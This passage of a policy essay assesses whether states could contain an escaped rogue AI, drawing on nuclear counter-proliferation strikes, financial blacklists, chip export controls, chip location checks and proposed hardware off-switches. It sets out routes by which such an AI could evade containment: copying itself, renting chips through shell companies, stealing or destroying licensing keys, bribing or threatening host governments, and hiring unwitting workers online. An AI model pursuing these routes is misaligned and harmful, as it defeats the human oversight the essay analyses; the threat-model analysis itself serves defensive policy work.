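There is more agreement about what Iraq did next. Reiter reports that Saddam Hussein put more resources into the programme and hid it. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005), the Duelfer Report, the CIA-led account of Iraq's weapons programmes, concluded that losing the reactor had pushed Iraq into secret uranium enrichment by the mid-1980s. Braut-Hegghammer (2011) goes further in *Revisiting Osirak*, concluding that the raid triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. The raid also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but a decade later the country was almost able to build a bomb.

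Whether Iraq already had a weapons programme in 1981 is still disputed. Reiter writes that in December 1979 Hussein ordered scientists to build a bomb. The answer affects how much the raid is to blame for what followed, but either way Iraq replaced a reactor that inspectors could visit with plants that foreign governments had trouble finding.

Fuhrmann and Kreps count France's refusal to resume helping Iraq's nuclear programme as one indirect benefit of the raid. Reiter is less sure that the raid was the reason, because François Mitterrand, who favoured tighter controls on nuclear exports, had become France's president a month before it.

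The delay, however long it was, did not end Iraq's programme. The programme ended only after Iraq invaded Kuwait, lost the resulting war in 1991, and underwent years of compulsory inspections. Inspectors found and dismantled facilities that the bombing had missed.

### Syria in 2007

The raid on Syria is the clearest success. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb a reactor that Syria was secretly building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Bush thought the mission would be easy but the political reaction would be severe, and he declined. Israel destroyed the reactor itself in September 2007.

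Syria bulldozed the ruins, did not retaliate and never rebuilt the reactor. Few leaders condemned Israel. Syria's secrecy may have helped Israel, because Syria could not protest loudly without admitting what it had built.

Timing also mattered. *The Begin Doctrine*, an analysis by the Israeli security institute INSS, notes that an attacker can bomb a reactor only before it becomes "hot". After that, an attack risks spreading radioactive material.

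### Iraq in 2003

In March 2003 the United States, Britain and their allies invaded Iraq, arguing that it had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Less than two weeks earlier, the IAEA had told the Security Council that its inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. After the invasion, American-led investigators concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991, and they found no significant stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

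The war and the violence that followed killed more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians and about 4,500 American troops. It was a mistaken preventive war of the kind Bas and Coe describe, except that their preventer believes the information it gets. The American and British governments had recent reports from inspectors in Iraq but did not trust them, partly because Iraq had deceived inspectors before.

Overwhelming force made this mistake possible, since a weaker state with the same false intelligence could not have conquered Iraq. An enforcer against rogue AI would need people with no stake in the decision to check its evidence, because its strength would not make its information accurate.

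### North Korea

North Korea deterred its enforcer, the United States, before it had a bomb. South Korea considered raiding the nuclear site at Yongbyon as early as 1991, and the United States seriously considered attacking it in 1994. William Perry, the American defence secretary at the time, later said that the United States had been "prepared to risk a war to stop it". But Seoul lies within range of North Korean artillery, and American officials judged the likely damage from a war too great. They settled for the Agreed Framework, a deal to supply North Korea with fuel in return for a nuclear freeze, which collapsed after 2002.

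By the end of 2017 North Korea had tested six nuclear bombs, as well as missiles that could probably reach the American mainland. Attacking the country was already dangerous in 1994 and could now bring nuclear retaliation. The United States has kept up sanctions but has not attacked.

Because North Korea escaped attack, it was also able to help Syria with the reactor that Israel later bombed. An enforcer that leaves one holdout alone may then have to deal with the countries that holdout supplies.

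### Iran since June 2025

In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than press coverage suggested, partly because neither Israel nor the United States had a history of open war with it. That reason no longer applied by 2025, because Israel and Iran had exchanged direct strikes in 2024. Fuhrmann and Kreps also doubted that an attack would work, because Iran had spread its facilities across several sites, might be hiding others, and had the engineers to rebuild. Those doubts have proved largely justified.

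Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States later joined in. Global Security Review's *How US and Israeli Attacks on Iran Will Reshape the Future* reports that the United States used 14 of the largest bunker-busting bombs and about 75 guided munitions against the nuclear facilities in Fordow and Natanz. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged every Iranian enrichment plant except one whose condition is unknown, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

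A leaked early American intelligence assessment put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon said in July 2025 that it was closer to two years.

On 28 February 2026, Israel and the United States attacked Iran again, killing its Supreme Leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials. Most of the reported targets were command posts, air defences, airfields and missile sites, but Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that nuclear facilities have also been hit in this war.

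The IAEA knows much less about Iran's nuclear programme now than it did before the bombing. It last estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, a short technical step from the 90 per cent used in weapons. That estimate is for 13 June 2025, and the agency cannot establish the stockpile's current size or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, has said the stockpile could be enough for as many as ten bombs, but stressed that this does not mean Iran has a bomb. Iran says its programme is peaceful.

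By November 2026, inspectors had not verified such material for 17 months, although IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). They did inspect the Bushehr power plant in September, but it runs on Russian uranium enriched to only 4.5 per cent.

The remaining enrichment plant, at Isfahan, is a particular worry. Iran declared it to the IAEA on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing began. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats told Reuters they believed it was in a tunnel network that the campaign had targeted.

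Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear sites. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Iran may well be using the threats as an excuse, but its worry has some basis, because inspectors' reports could help an attacker choose targets. Washington has offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme.

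In Bas and Coe's model, a state trying to prevent proliferation becomes more suspicious with each period without news. The strikes set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but then there was no news for a long time about what remains. That increases the risk of another war over a programme that is not close to a bomb, and the risk that Iran builds a bomb before anyone notices.

### What the war with Iran has cost

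On the first day of the war, its deadliest reported strike hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. At least one American missile struck the school, and more than 100 children died, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026).

The exact toll and the cause are less certain. Press TV, an Iranian state outlet, reported 168 civilian deaths in *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026). *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg investigation that counted at least 123 children among the dead. Officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review told Bloomberg that outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI had contributed to the strike.

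The war has damaged the economies of countries that had no part in the decision to attack. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is a U.S.-Iran Deal Within Reach* describes how, by June, the war had closed the Strait of Hormuz, the main sea route for Gulf oil, caused oil shocks around the world, and affected forecasts of global growth.

Iran has also kept some power to deter further attacks. Nakhoul and Irish (2026), in *Trump and Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens*, report that President Trump held off on resuming heavy bombing because he had been persuaded that it would not change the outcome and might lead Iran to hit energy sites in the Gulf. He turned instead to a naval blockade, hoping that economic pain would force concessions on the nuclear programme. Iran's leaders responded by raising their demands.

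The two countries signed a memorandum in June meant to end the war. In early December, ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported that talks had stalled and that the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than at the start.

After two campaigns, nobody has shown that Iran has a bomb, and its known enrichment plants are destroyed or badly damaged. That is an achievement if it lasts. But inspectors cannot account for the uranium, and many of the people harmed in securing this delay had no say in Iran's nuclear policy.

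### Why some targets were easier than others

Force worked best against a few large, fixed targets that the attacker could find, in countries that could not strike back decisively. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 met these conditions. North Korea did not, because it could retaliate too painfully, and neither did Iran, which had dispersed its programme and could threaten the world's oil supply.

A nuclear programme is also easier to stop when it depends on one facility. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so a country with only one facility for making either can lose years of work in a single raid. Duplicate facilities reduce the attacker's advantage. Suppose a programme has six sites, the number of Iranian facilities that Fuhrmann lists as probable targets, and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one. If every site performs a different essential step, destroying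 any of them stops the programme, and the attacker is almost certain to succeed. If each site can do the whole job alone, the attacker must destroy all six, and its chance of success falls to 53 per cent. If there is also a seventh such site that the attacker does not know about, that chance is zero.

The chips and factories behind a large new training run are more like the first case, because the AI needs several scarce things at once. Copies of an AI that are already running are more like the second, since each can keep running without the others. Copying one to another machine would also take far less time than rebuilding a reactor, so even a successful strike might delay the AI by only hours, while the raid on Osiraq may have delayed Iraq's program by years.

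## Could control of chips and finance let one state enforce isolation without force?

A country that loses a data centre to an air strike can rebuild it, but it may be unable to make the chips that go inside and may depend on foreign banks to pay for them. A state that controls the supply of chips or the processing of payments can punish a country that hosts a rogue AI by cutting off its access, without needing its consent or sending troops.

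### How a network gives one state power

*Weaponized interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes two ways for a state to exploit a network that others rely on. The state can gather information from the traffic (the "panopticon effect") or deny an adversary access (the "chokepoint effect"). It can do this only if it has legal power over the network's hubs and has domestic institutions able to use that power.

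One of their case studies is SWIFT, the Belgian-based system that banks use to send each other payment instructions. SWIFT disconnected many Iranian banks in 2012, after the European Union ordered it to. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear deal with Iran and reimposed sanctions that also applied to foreign companies, including some with no presence in America. Britain, France and Germany objected and set up a company called INSTEX to help European firms trade with Iran without using dollars. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, and closed in 2023. Few European firms wanted to risk their American business for sales to Iran.

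Both effects would be useful against a rogue AI. Payment records might reveal who was renting chips under a false name, and banks could then freeze the account.

### What financial blacklists have achieved

The longest test of this method is the campaign against money laundering. In 1989 the G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which now has about 40 members. Its standards require banks to check who their customers are and report suspicious payments. Officials from other countries assess how well each government applies the standards. The FATF can put a country with serious weaknesses on its "grey list" and set a deadline for reforms. The worst cases go on the "black list", which in 2025 consisted of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. The FATF asks all governments to make their banks treat those countries with extra caution or to restrict dealings with them.

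Most of the pressure comes from banks, because the FATF can't fine anyone. If a Kenyan factory pays a Vietnamese supplier in dollars, their banks usually settle the payment through accounts at banks in New York, a process called dollar clearing. A foreign bank that loses access to those accounts can barely do business in dollars. The US Treasury can order American banks to close the accounts, and American prosecutors can punish foreign banks that misuse them. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay $8.9 billion for moving money on behalf of clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. A bank in a third country therefore has good reason to be wary of customers in a listed country, whatever its own government thinks of the list.

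This has persuaded many governments to change their laws. The FATF put 23 countries and territories on an earlier list in 2000 and 2001, and had removed them all by October 2006. Julia Morse, a political scientist, found in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that listed countries were quicker to make terrorist financing a crime, partly because of pressure from banks and investors. Pakistan was on the grey list from 2018 to 2022 and had to complete 34 reforms. During that time, a Pakistani court jailed the founder of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba for financing terrorism.

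Changing the law is easier than changing what companies do. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and emailed thousands of firms that set up companies for other people, in more than 180 countries. Nearly half of the replies did not ask for proper identification. Firms in well-known tax havens were stricter on average than firms in rich countries such as the United States. An AI using an anonymous company to hide might therefore face some of the weakest checks in the enforcer's own territory.

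The lists also hurt people who have nothing to do with money laundering. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimated that grey-listing cuts a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of its GDP. Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) used SWIFT data and found that listed countries received up to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad. Poor countries are especially exposed because banks earn little from them and may find it cheaper to close an account than to investigate it. In 2013 Barclays decided to close the accounts of many British money-transfer firms, including some that Somali families relied on for money from relatives abroad.

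A blacklist of countries with poor controls on AI could do similar damage. Many governments on it would want to find a rogue AI but have no investigators. Listing them before offering help would make them poorer but no more able to comply.

### Who gains from a boycott

Financial pressure has much less effect on a country that has already lost most of its foreign banking. North Korea has been on the black list for over a decade, but the FBI says its hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. A rogue AI could steal money the same way, and it would be hard to threaten a host like North Korea with a punishment it wasn't already suffering.

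Other countries profit by trading with the target. Before 2022, India bought hardly any Russian crude oil. Once Western countries had cut their purchases, Russia offered discounts, and by 2023 it supplied more than a third of India's crude imports. In *Busted Sanctions* (2015), Bryan Early studied American sanctions since 1950 and found that they were much less likely to succeed when third countries traded with the target. Some of these countries were American allies, which could trade with less fear of punishment.

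Sandler's study of global challenges, which includes trade boycotts, finds that in some problems where only some parties cooperate, the others can wipe out the cooperators' gains. A boycott leaves the host short only if the remaining sellers can't replace everything the boycotters supplied. Suppose the host needs 100 units and used to get 90 from the boycotters and 10 from other sellers. If the other sellers can provide 90 more, the boycott achieves nothing. If they can provide only 20 more, the host has to manage with 30.

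A chip boycott should be much harder to undo than an oil boycott, because oil sellers can redirect a tanker in days, while building a factory for advanced chips takes years. But the host in this example still has 30 units, and a rogue AI might need just one to survive.

### Who controls the supply of chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the AI chip supply chain with the nuclear one. The dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers restrict each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Belfield proposes using this concentration for a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which only countries that accept international safeguards could import the best chips.

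| Bottleneck | Main suppliers | Governments with direct power over them |
|---|---|---|
| Designing leading AI chips | Nvidia, AMD and a few large technology companies | United States |
| Manufacturing them | TSMC, and to a lesser extent Samsung | Taiwan, South Korea |
| The most advanced chip-etching machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |

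Chips were in short supply in late 2026, even for customers whose access nobody was trying to block. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that memory, manufacturing capacity and advanced packaging, the step that joins the parts of a chip together, had all struggled to keep up with demand.

No government controls the whole chain, but the United States comes closest because it claims authority over many chips made abroad with American technology, wherever their buyers are. That claim works best when the other governments in the table cooperate.

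### American export controls in late 2026

The United States has required licences to export advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but it has changed how strict the rules are several times. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that would also have covered the weights of some AI models. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), industry and American partners protested, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

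In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 per cent of the proceeds. The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the Commerce Department's presumption that it would refuse licences for such sales. The conditions in the Federal Register capped shipments of each product to China and Macau at half of what its maker sold for use in the United States. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the third quarter of 2026 and then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

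In November 2026 the department tightened the controls again with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of smuggling, though it exempts many American-owned companies. It also places restrictions on data centres anywhere in the world that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or lose their own access to chips. An enforcer could threaten a rogue AI's hosts in much the same way.

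The rule would be little use against a rogue AI. It applies only to customers based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China, and only above a threshold of 12 million units of "total processing performance". An Nvidia H100 chip counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 chips. The rule would not cover a rogue AI that rented eight chips through a shell company in Ireland.

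Nvidia's own measures might help more. According to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026), the company will require the smaller cloud firms that buy its chips to verify their users' identities and locations. If the firms do these checks properly, it would be harder for an AI to rent chips under a false name.

Their record so far isn't reassuring. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of diverting chips to China. Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider in November 2023, when it had no customers and had never run a data centre. Megaspeed ended that year with $5.7 million in cash, then raised billions and spent them on chips. Nvidia reportedly put it on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it.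 Investigators have yet to establish how much Nvidia knew.

### How many chips get through

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced AI chips reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025. Such estimates come from statistical models built on the cases that investigators and journalists have uncovered, so they depend heavily on how much of the trade the models assume remains hidden.

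Trade records offer a separate check on part of the traffic. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in those two years, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, thinks the gap fits large-scale smuggling, though it does not prove it. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, also found signs of restricted chips reaching China through purchases by universities. Russia has its own suppliers. Bloomberg reported that more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million had reached it through an Indian pharmaceutical company, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

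The controls may still be worth having because they raise the price of chips in China and make it harder to assemble the largest clusters. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University, whom Tavenner interviewed, says that enforcement aims to disrupt large smuggling rings and that stopping all smuggling would be impossible.

Isolating an AI requires much more than that. Eight H200 chips have about 1.1 terabytes of memory, just enough to hold the weights of the largest openly available models. If all 450,000 smuggled chips were as capable as the H200, they would fill about 56,000 eight-chip servers. An enforcer that intercepted 99 per cent of the chips would still miss enough to fill more than 500 servers.

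### Substitutes

China can also make its own chips. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, argues that the controls may help Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese companies by removing their strongest competitor, Nvidia. This is an investor's view and may exaggerate how quickly these companies can fill the gap. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, found that even H200 sales to China did not appear to be altering its drive to replace American technology.

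Congress is trying to slow Chinese chip production at an earlier step, the supply of chipmaking machines. McGuire expects it to pass the MATCH Act by the end of 2026. The act would stop ASML from selling immersion lithography machines to China, which already cannot buy the company's more advanced machines. Chinese factories would keep the machines they already have, though these might be harder to maintain.

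Chinese chips could weaken American control even if they were worse than American ones, because an AI could run more slowly on them or spread itself over more of them. Once China could produce them in quantity, the United States could no longer cut off every host's supply by itself. It would need China to cut off supply too, which would bring back the weakest-link problem with two suppliers instead of 200 hosts. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) takes an even more pessimistic view, that "any single point of control will be circumvented".

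### How long the existing chips would last

If an enforcer could stop all new supplies, a host would have to rely on the chips it already had until they failed.

The evidence on how quickly chips fail is patchy. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a failure rate of 0.3 a year, based on data from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. Titan's 18,688 GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing, but it had an unusually bad batch, and many of the replacements were more reliable. More recently, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, and more than half came from GPU problems. That is about one GPU fault a year for every ten chips, and some faults needed only a restart.

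The table shows how long a host would have at least eight working chips on average if the chips failed at a steady rate and it could not replace any.

| Chips at the start | Failure rate of 0.3 a year | Failure rate of 0.1 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.3 years | 7 years |
| 100 | 8 years | 25 years |
| 1,000 | 16 years | 48 years |

The longest times are unrealistic, since old chips wear out faster and cooling systems, power supplies and memory would fail too. But a host could keep spare chips switched off until it needed them. A host with 100 chips could probably keep one copy of the AI running for most of a decade.

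A large training cluster is more vulnerable. A host with 10,000 chips would lose half of them in 2.3 years at the higher rate, or seven years at the lower one. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) estimated, from two and a half years of error data on a system that included A100 and H100 chips, that large systems need 5 to 20 per cent spare capacity to cope with failures. A supply cut would therefore do more to limit the AI's growth than to destroy it.

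It would also miss any chips that had left the factory but were not yet in use. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November 2026, waiting to enter mainland China.

### Which hosts an enforcer could reach

Finance and chips together would give the United States considerable power over some hosts and little over others.

| Host | Effect of losing bank access | Effect of losing new chips |
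|---|---|---|
| A cloud company in a country that trades heavily in dollars | Severe within days | Slow |
| A government already under heavy sanctions | Small | Slow, and smuggling would weaken it |
| China | Severe, but very costly for everyone else too | Partial, and shrinking as its own chips improve |
| A criminal group with a smuggled server | Small if it uses cryptocurrency | None until the server fails |
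| A university whose computers the AI has hijacked | None, since it does not know it is a host | None for years |

As with any enforcer, tighter control over the hosts it can reach would not make up for those it can't.

### Chips that report their location

Making chips easier to find after their sale could extend an enforcer's reach. The Chip Security Act, which Congress was considering adding to its annual defence bill in late 2026, would require exporters to use some method of checking whether chips have been diverted. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a version that a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the Act becomes law to impose this requirement. Rehman, who writes as an amateur, also argues that the bill should require surprise inspections instead of "periodic" ones, because a smuggler who knew the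 date could bring the chips back for the day.

Feldgoise and two colleagues assessed five types of check and thought only physical inspections and ping-based verification were good enough. In ping-based verification, a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 2 milliseconds, the chip must be within 200 kilometres. Delaying the reply can make the chip seem further away than it is, but not closer. A server in Singapore would wait at least 26 milliseconds for a reply from a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away.

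The team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. The team still recommends inspections as a follow-up.

The industry disagrees about whether the technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said staff from Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him they could do it. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* also finds that a software-only version looks feasible and fairly cheap.

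A chip's location would still not identify its user. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American company or an intermediary with links to China. A rogue AI renting that chip would also pass the location check, because the chip would be where it was supposed to be. A host that bought chips illegally could disconnect them from the internet. The enforcer would learn from the missing replies that the chips had disappeared, but not where they had gone.

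### Chips that stop without permission

A remote off-switch would let an enforcer act even without knowing where a chip was. An ordinary "off" signal would not work, because a host could shield the chip and keep it offline. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes a chip that stops by default unless it keeps receiving permission:

1. The chip generates a long random number and sends it to whoever authorises its use.
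2. The authoriser signs that number with a secret key and returns it as a licence.
3. The chip checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and the chip stops working when none is left.

Because each licence is tied to a different random number, a host cannot reuse an old licence. Petrie would put thousands of these checks on every chip, each controlling a small but essential part of the chip's work. To unlock the chip, someone would have to disable most of the checks without damaging nearby circuits. Even 10,000 checks would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100.

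If one state controlled the licences that chips needed to run, it could stop those chips in any country without help from the government there. This could make isolation close to a best-shot problem for the chips covered. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms*, a 2025 study of ways to verify responsible AI development, describes a gentler version in which a chip without a licence keeps running at reduced capacity.

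But the switch does not exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 proposals for controlling AI through hardware and finds that the ones most useful for enforcing a treaty are also the least mature. It cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely. If chipmakers had started in December 2026, the controls would not be widespread until some time between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Chips sold before then would have no switch, and many would still work. Chinese chipmakers might never add one, or might keep the keys in China.

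The enforcer would also have to know which licences to refuse. A rogue AI renting chips from a respectable cloud company would be covered by that company's licences. Until investigators traced it, the only sure way to stop it would be to let every licence in the world expire, which would also take AI away from the hospitals, banks and power companies that relied on it.

### The switch as a target

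Anyone who stole the signing keys could issue unlimited licences, and anyone who destroyed every copy would permanently disable the chips. Petrie suggests keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to approve each licence.

That last safeguard involves a trade-off, because requiring more signatures makes it harder to issue licences with stolen keys but easier to stop the chips. Suppose seven governments each hold one key. If a licence needs four signatures, a thief must steal four keys to issue one, and someone who wants to stop the chips must block four. If a licence needs six, the thief must steal six, but blocking any two stops the chips. In general, with n keys and m required signatures, a thief must steal m keys to issue licences, and stopping the chips requires blocking n − m + 1.

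If all seven must sign, any one government can stop every chip by withholding its signature, which is a pure case of the best-shot rule. But one government could also shut down the world's AI chips over a trade dispute, and a successful attack on a single key-holder could have the same effect. Ansari lists concerns about sovereignty among the main threats to controlling AI through computing power, and few governments would want to run their economies on chips that a foreign rival could switch off.

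A rogue AI skilled at hacking would have reason to attack the licensing system first. If it stole enough keys, it could license its own chips. If it destroyed the keys, the chips investigators were using to search for it would stop within days, while it kept running on older chips that had no switch.

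## What changes when the AI can bargain with its hosts?

Chips without an off-switch still need somebody to house and power them, and a rogue AI could pay for that. Campaigns against disease and nuclear weapons never had this problem, because neither a virus nor a stock of uranium can bribe a government or look for a buyer.

### What an AI could offer or threaten

Money is the simplest thing an AI could offer a host. METR thought an AI could make hundreds of millions of dollars a year from email scams, which would easily pay a small company or a militia but might not tempt a rich government. Services could be worth more, because a capable AI might design drugs or weapons, plan military operations, protect the host's computer networks or break into those of the host's rivals. A ruler who fears a coup might value help with surveillance more than money.

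In return, the AI would get help hiding as well as electricity. *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI*, an online essay, points out that an escaped AI has to hide, improve itself and gather resources, but these tasks conflict because a large training run is hard to hide. The essay argues that an AI working with a power-hungry billionaire would have an advantage. A government could shelter it even better, since it can keep inspectors out.

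An AI could also threaten to shut down a host's power grid, publish its leaders' secrets or sabotage hospitals that had come to rely on it. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses bargaining theory to explain why threats can work. Each side can count only on what it would have if talks failed. If a government has 10 and would lose 4 to cyberattacks after turning the AI away, it might accept any deal that leaves it with more than 6. It could then end up worse off than if it had never dealt with the AI. Threats are risky for the AI too, because a government under attack has a stronger reason to ask an enforcer for help.

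*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a scenario exercise in Washington in which the players took a few months to shut down a rogue AI internationally. By then the AI was hiding on a few computers, and the players largely agreed that it could probably rebuild its power from there, perhaps by manipulating people or hacking. They included AI experts and former officials, but their opinion at the end of a game is weak evidence of what a real AI could do.

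### People who do not know whom they serve

Many of the AI's helpers might never knowingly make a deal with it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes how an AI could commit a crime by hiring people through online job platforms and giving each a small part of the work. The workers would not need to know they were taking part in a crime. It is unclear who would be responsible, because the law treats the AI as software, which cannot have criminal intent, and may treat the workers as innocent.

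A marketplace for such work already exists. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertises more than 787,000 profiles of people AI agents can hire for physical tasks. Krook quotes one job in which an AI agent was looking for someone to meet its user outside a club in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold Pepsi.

In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) examined the 303 jobs publicly listed on the site on 20 February 2026. At least 99 were posted through channels meant for software, though people may have been behind some of them. The site's data labelled all 99 employers "human", so workers couldn't reliably tell whether an AI was hiring them. Median pay across all 303 jobs was 25 dollars per worker. Some jobs involved setting up fraudulent accounts, standing in for someone else or checking out a location, all of which could help an AI trying to rent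 chips under a false name.

The market is less busy than you would expect from its number of profiles. Of the 37 jobs the site listed as completed, 35 had no record of a worker filling them. But a rogue AI trying only to survive would need very few people.

An enforcer can't deter people who don't know that they are hosts. Krook proposes making workers liable for well-known risks even if they meant no harm, which would give them a reason to ask questions. Platforms would probably achieve more by screening jobs, because somebody earning 25 dollars can do little to investigate an employer. Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple screening rules, which flagged 52 of the 303 jobs with only one false alarm.

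### The host's choice

A host that knows what it is dealing with has to weigh the AI's offer against the reasons to refuse. Let s be the host's own stake in containing the AI, t any side payment for cooperating, p the chance that the enforcer detects and punishes a host, F the size of the punishment, and b the value of the AI's offer. The host cooperates with isolation if:

s + t + pF ≥ b

Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 20 possible hosts and the AI's offer is worth 5 billion dollars. Each host has a stake of 1 billion in containing the AI, so each needs another 4 billion to make refusing worthwhile. Anyone paying the hosts to refuse would have to spend 80 billion to cover all 20, while the AI needs to pay only one. If the AI raised its offer by 1 billion, the payer would have to spend 20 billion more.

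With an even chance of detection, a punishment of 8 billion has an expected cost to the host of 4 billion, which closes the same gap without any payment. The enforcer can threaten all 20 hosts at once, and as Schelling pointed out, a threat costs little when it works, but it works only if the hosts believe it.

| Situation | What refusing is worth, in billions (s + t + pF) | AI's offer, in billions | Does the host refuse? |
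|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or punishment | 1 | 5 | No |
| Side payment of 4 billion | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| Punishment of 8 billion, even chance of detection | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| The same, but the host thinks the enforcer will act on only half of its detections | 3 | 5 | No |
| Punishment of 8 billion, but the AI helps the host hide and cuts the chance of detection to one in five | 2.6 | 5 | No |
| Side payment of 2 billion, plus a punishment of 4 billion with an even chance of detection | 5 | 5 | Yes |

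Confiscating the AI's money would allow a smaller punishment. If the enforcer took back the 5 billion whenever it caught a host, the offer would be worth only 2.5 billion on average, and a further penalty of 3 billion would be enough.

Hosts may have good reason to doubt the threat. Sandler (2003), in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism*, notes that a country with lucrative contracts in a state that sponsors terrorism will not support hostile action against that state. Countries also leave such action to one another, much as players did in the best-shot experiments.

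A host's own stake may also give it less reason to refuse than it seems, because refusing protects the host only if all the others refuse too. If a host thinks that each of the other 19 will refuse with probability 0.9, the chance that they all do is about 14 per cent, so its stake of 1 billion is worth only about 0.14 billion. Buying off 20 hosts that distrust one another this much would cost about 97 billion instead of 80 billion.

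### Defending every front

Clark and Konrad model this kind of imbalance in *Asymmetric Conflict* (2007) as a war in which the defender must hold every front. Each side decides how much to spend, instead of having a fixed budget as in the similar game described earlier, and neither can recover the money. A side's chance of winning a front equals its share of the total spending there, so a defender that spends 3 against the attacker's 1 has a 75 per cent chance of holding that front.

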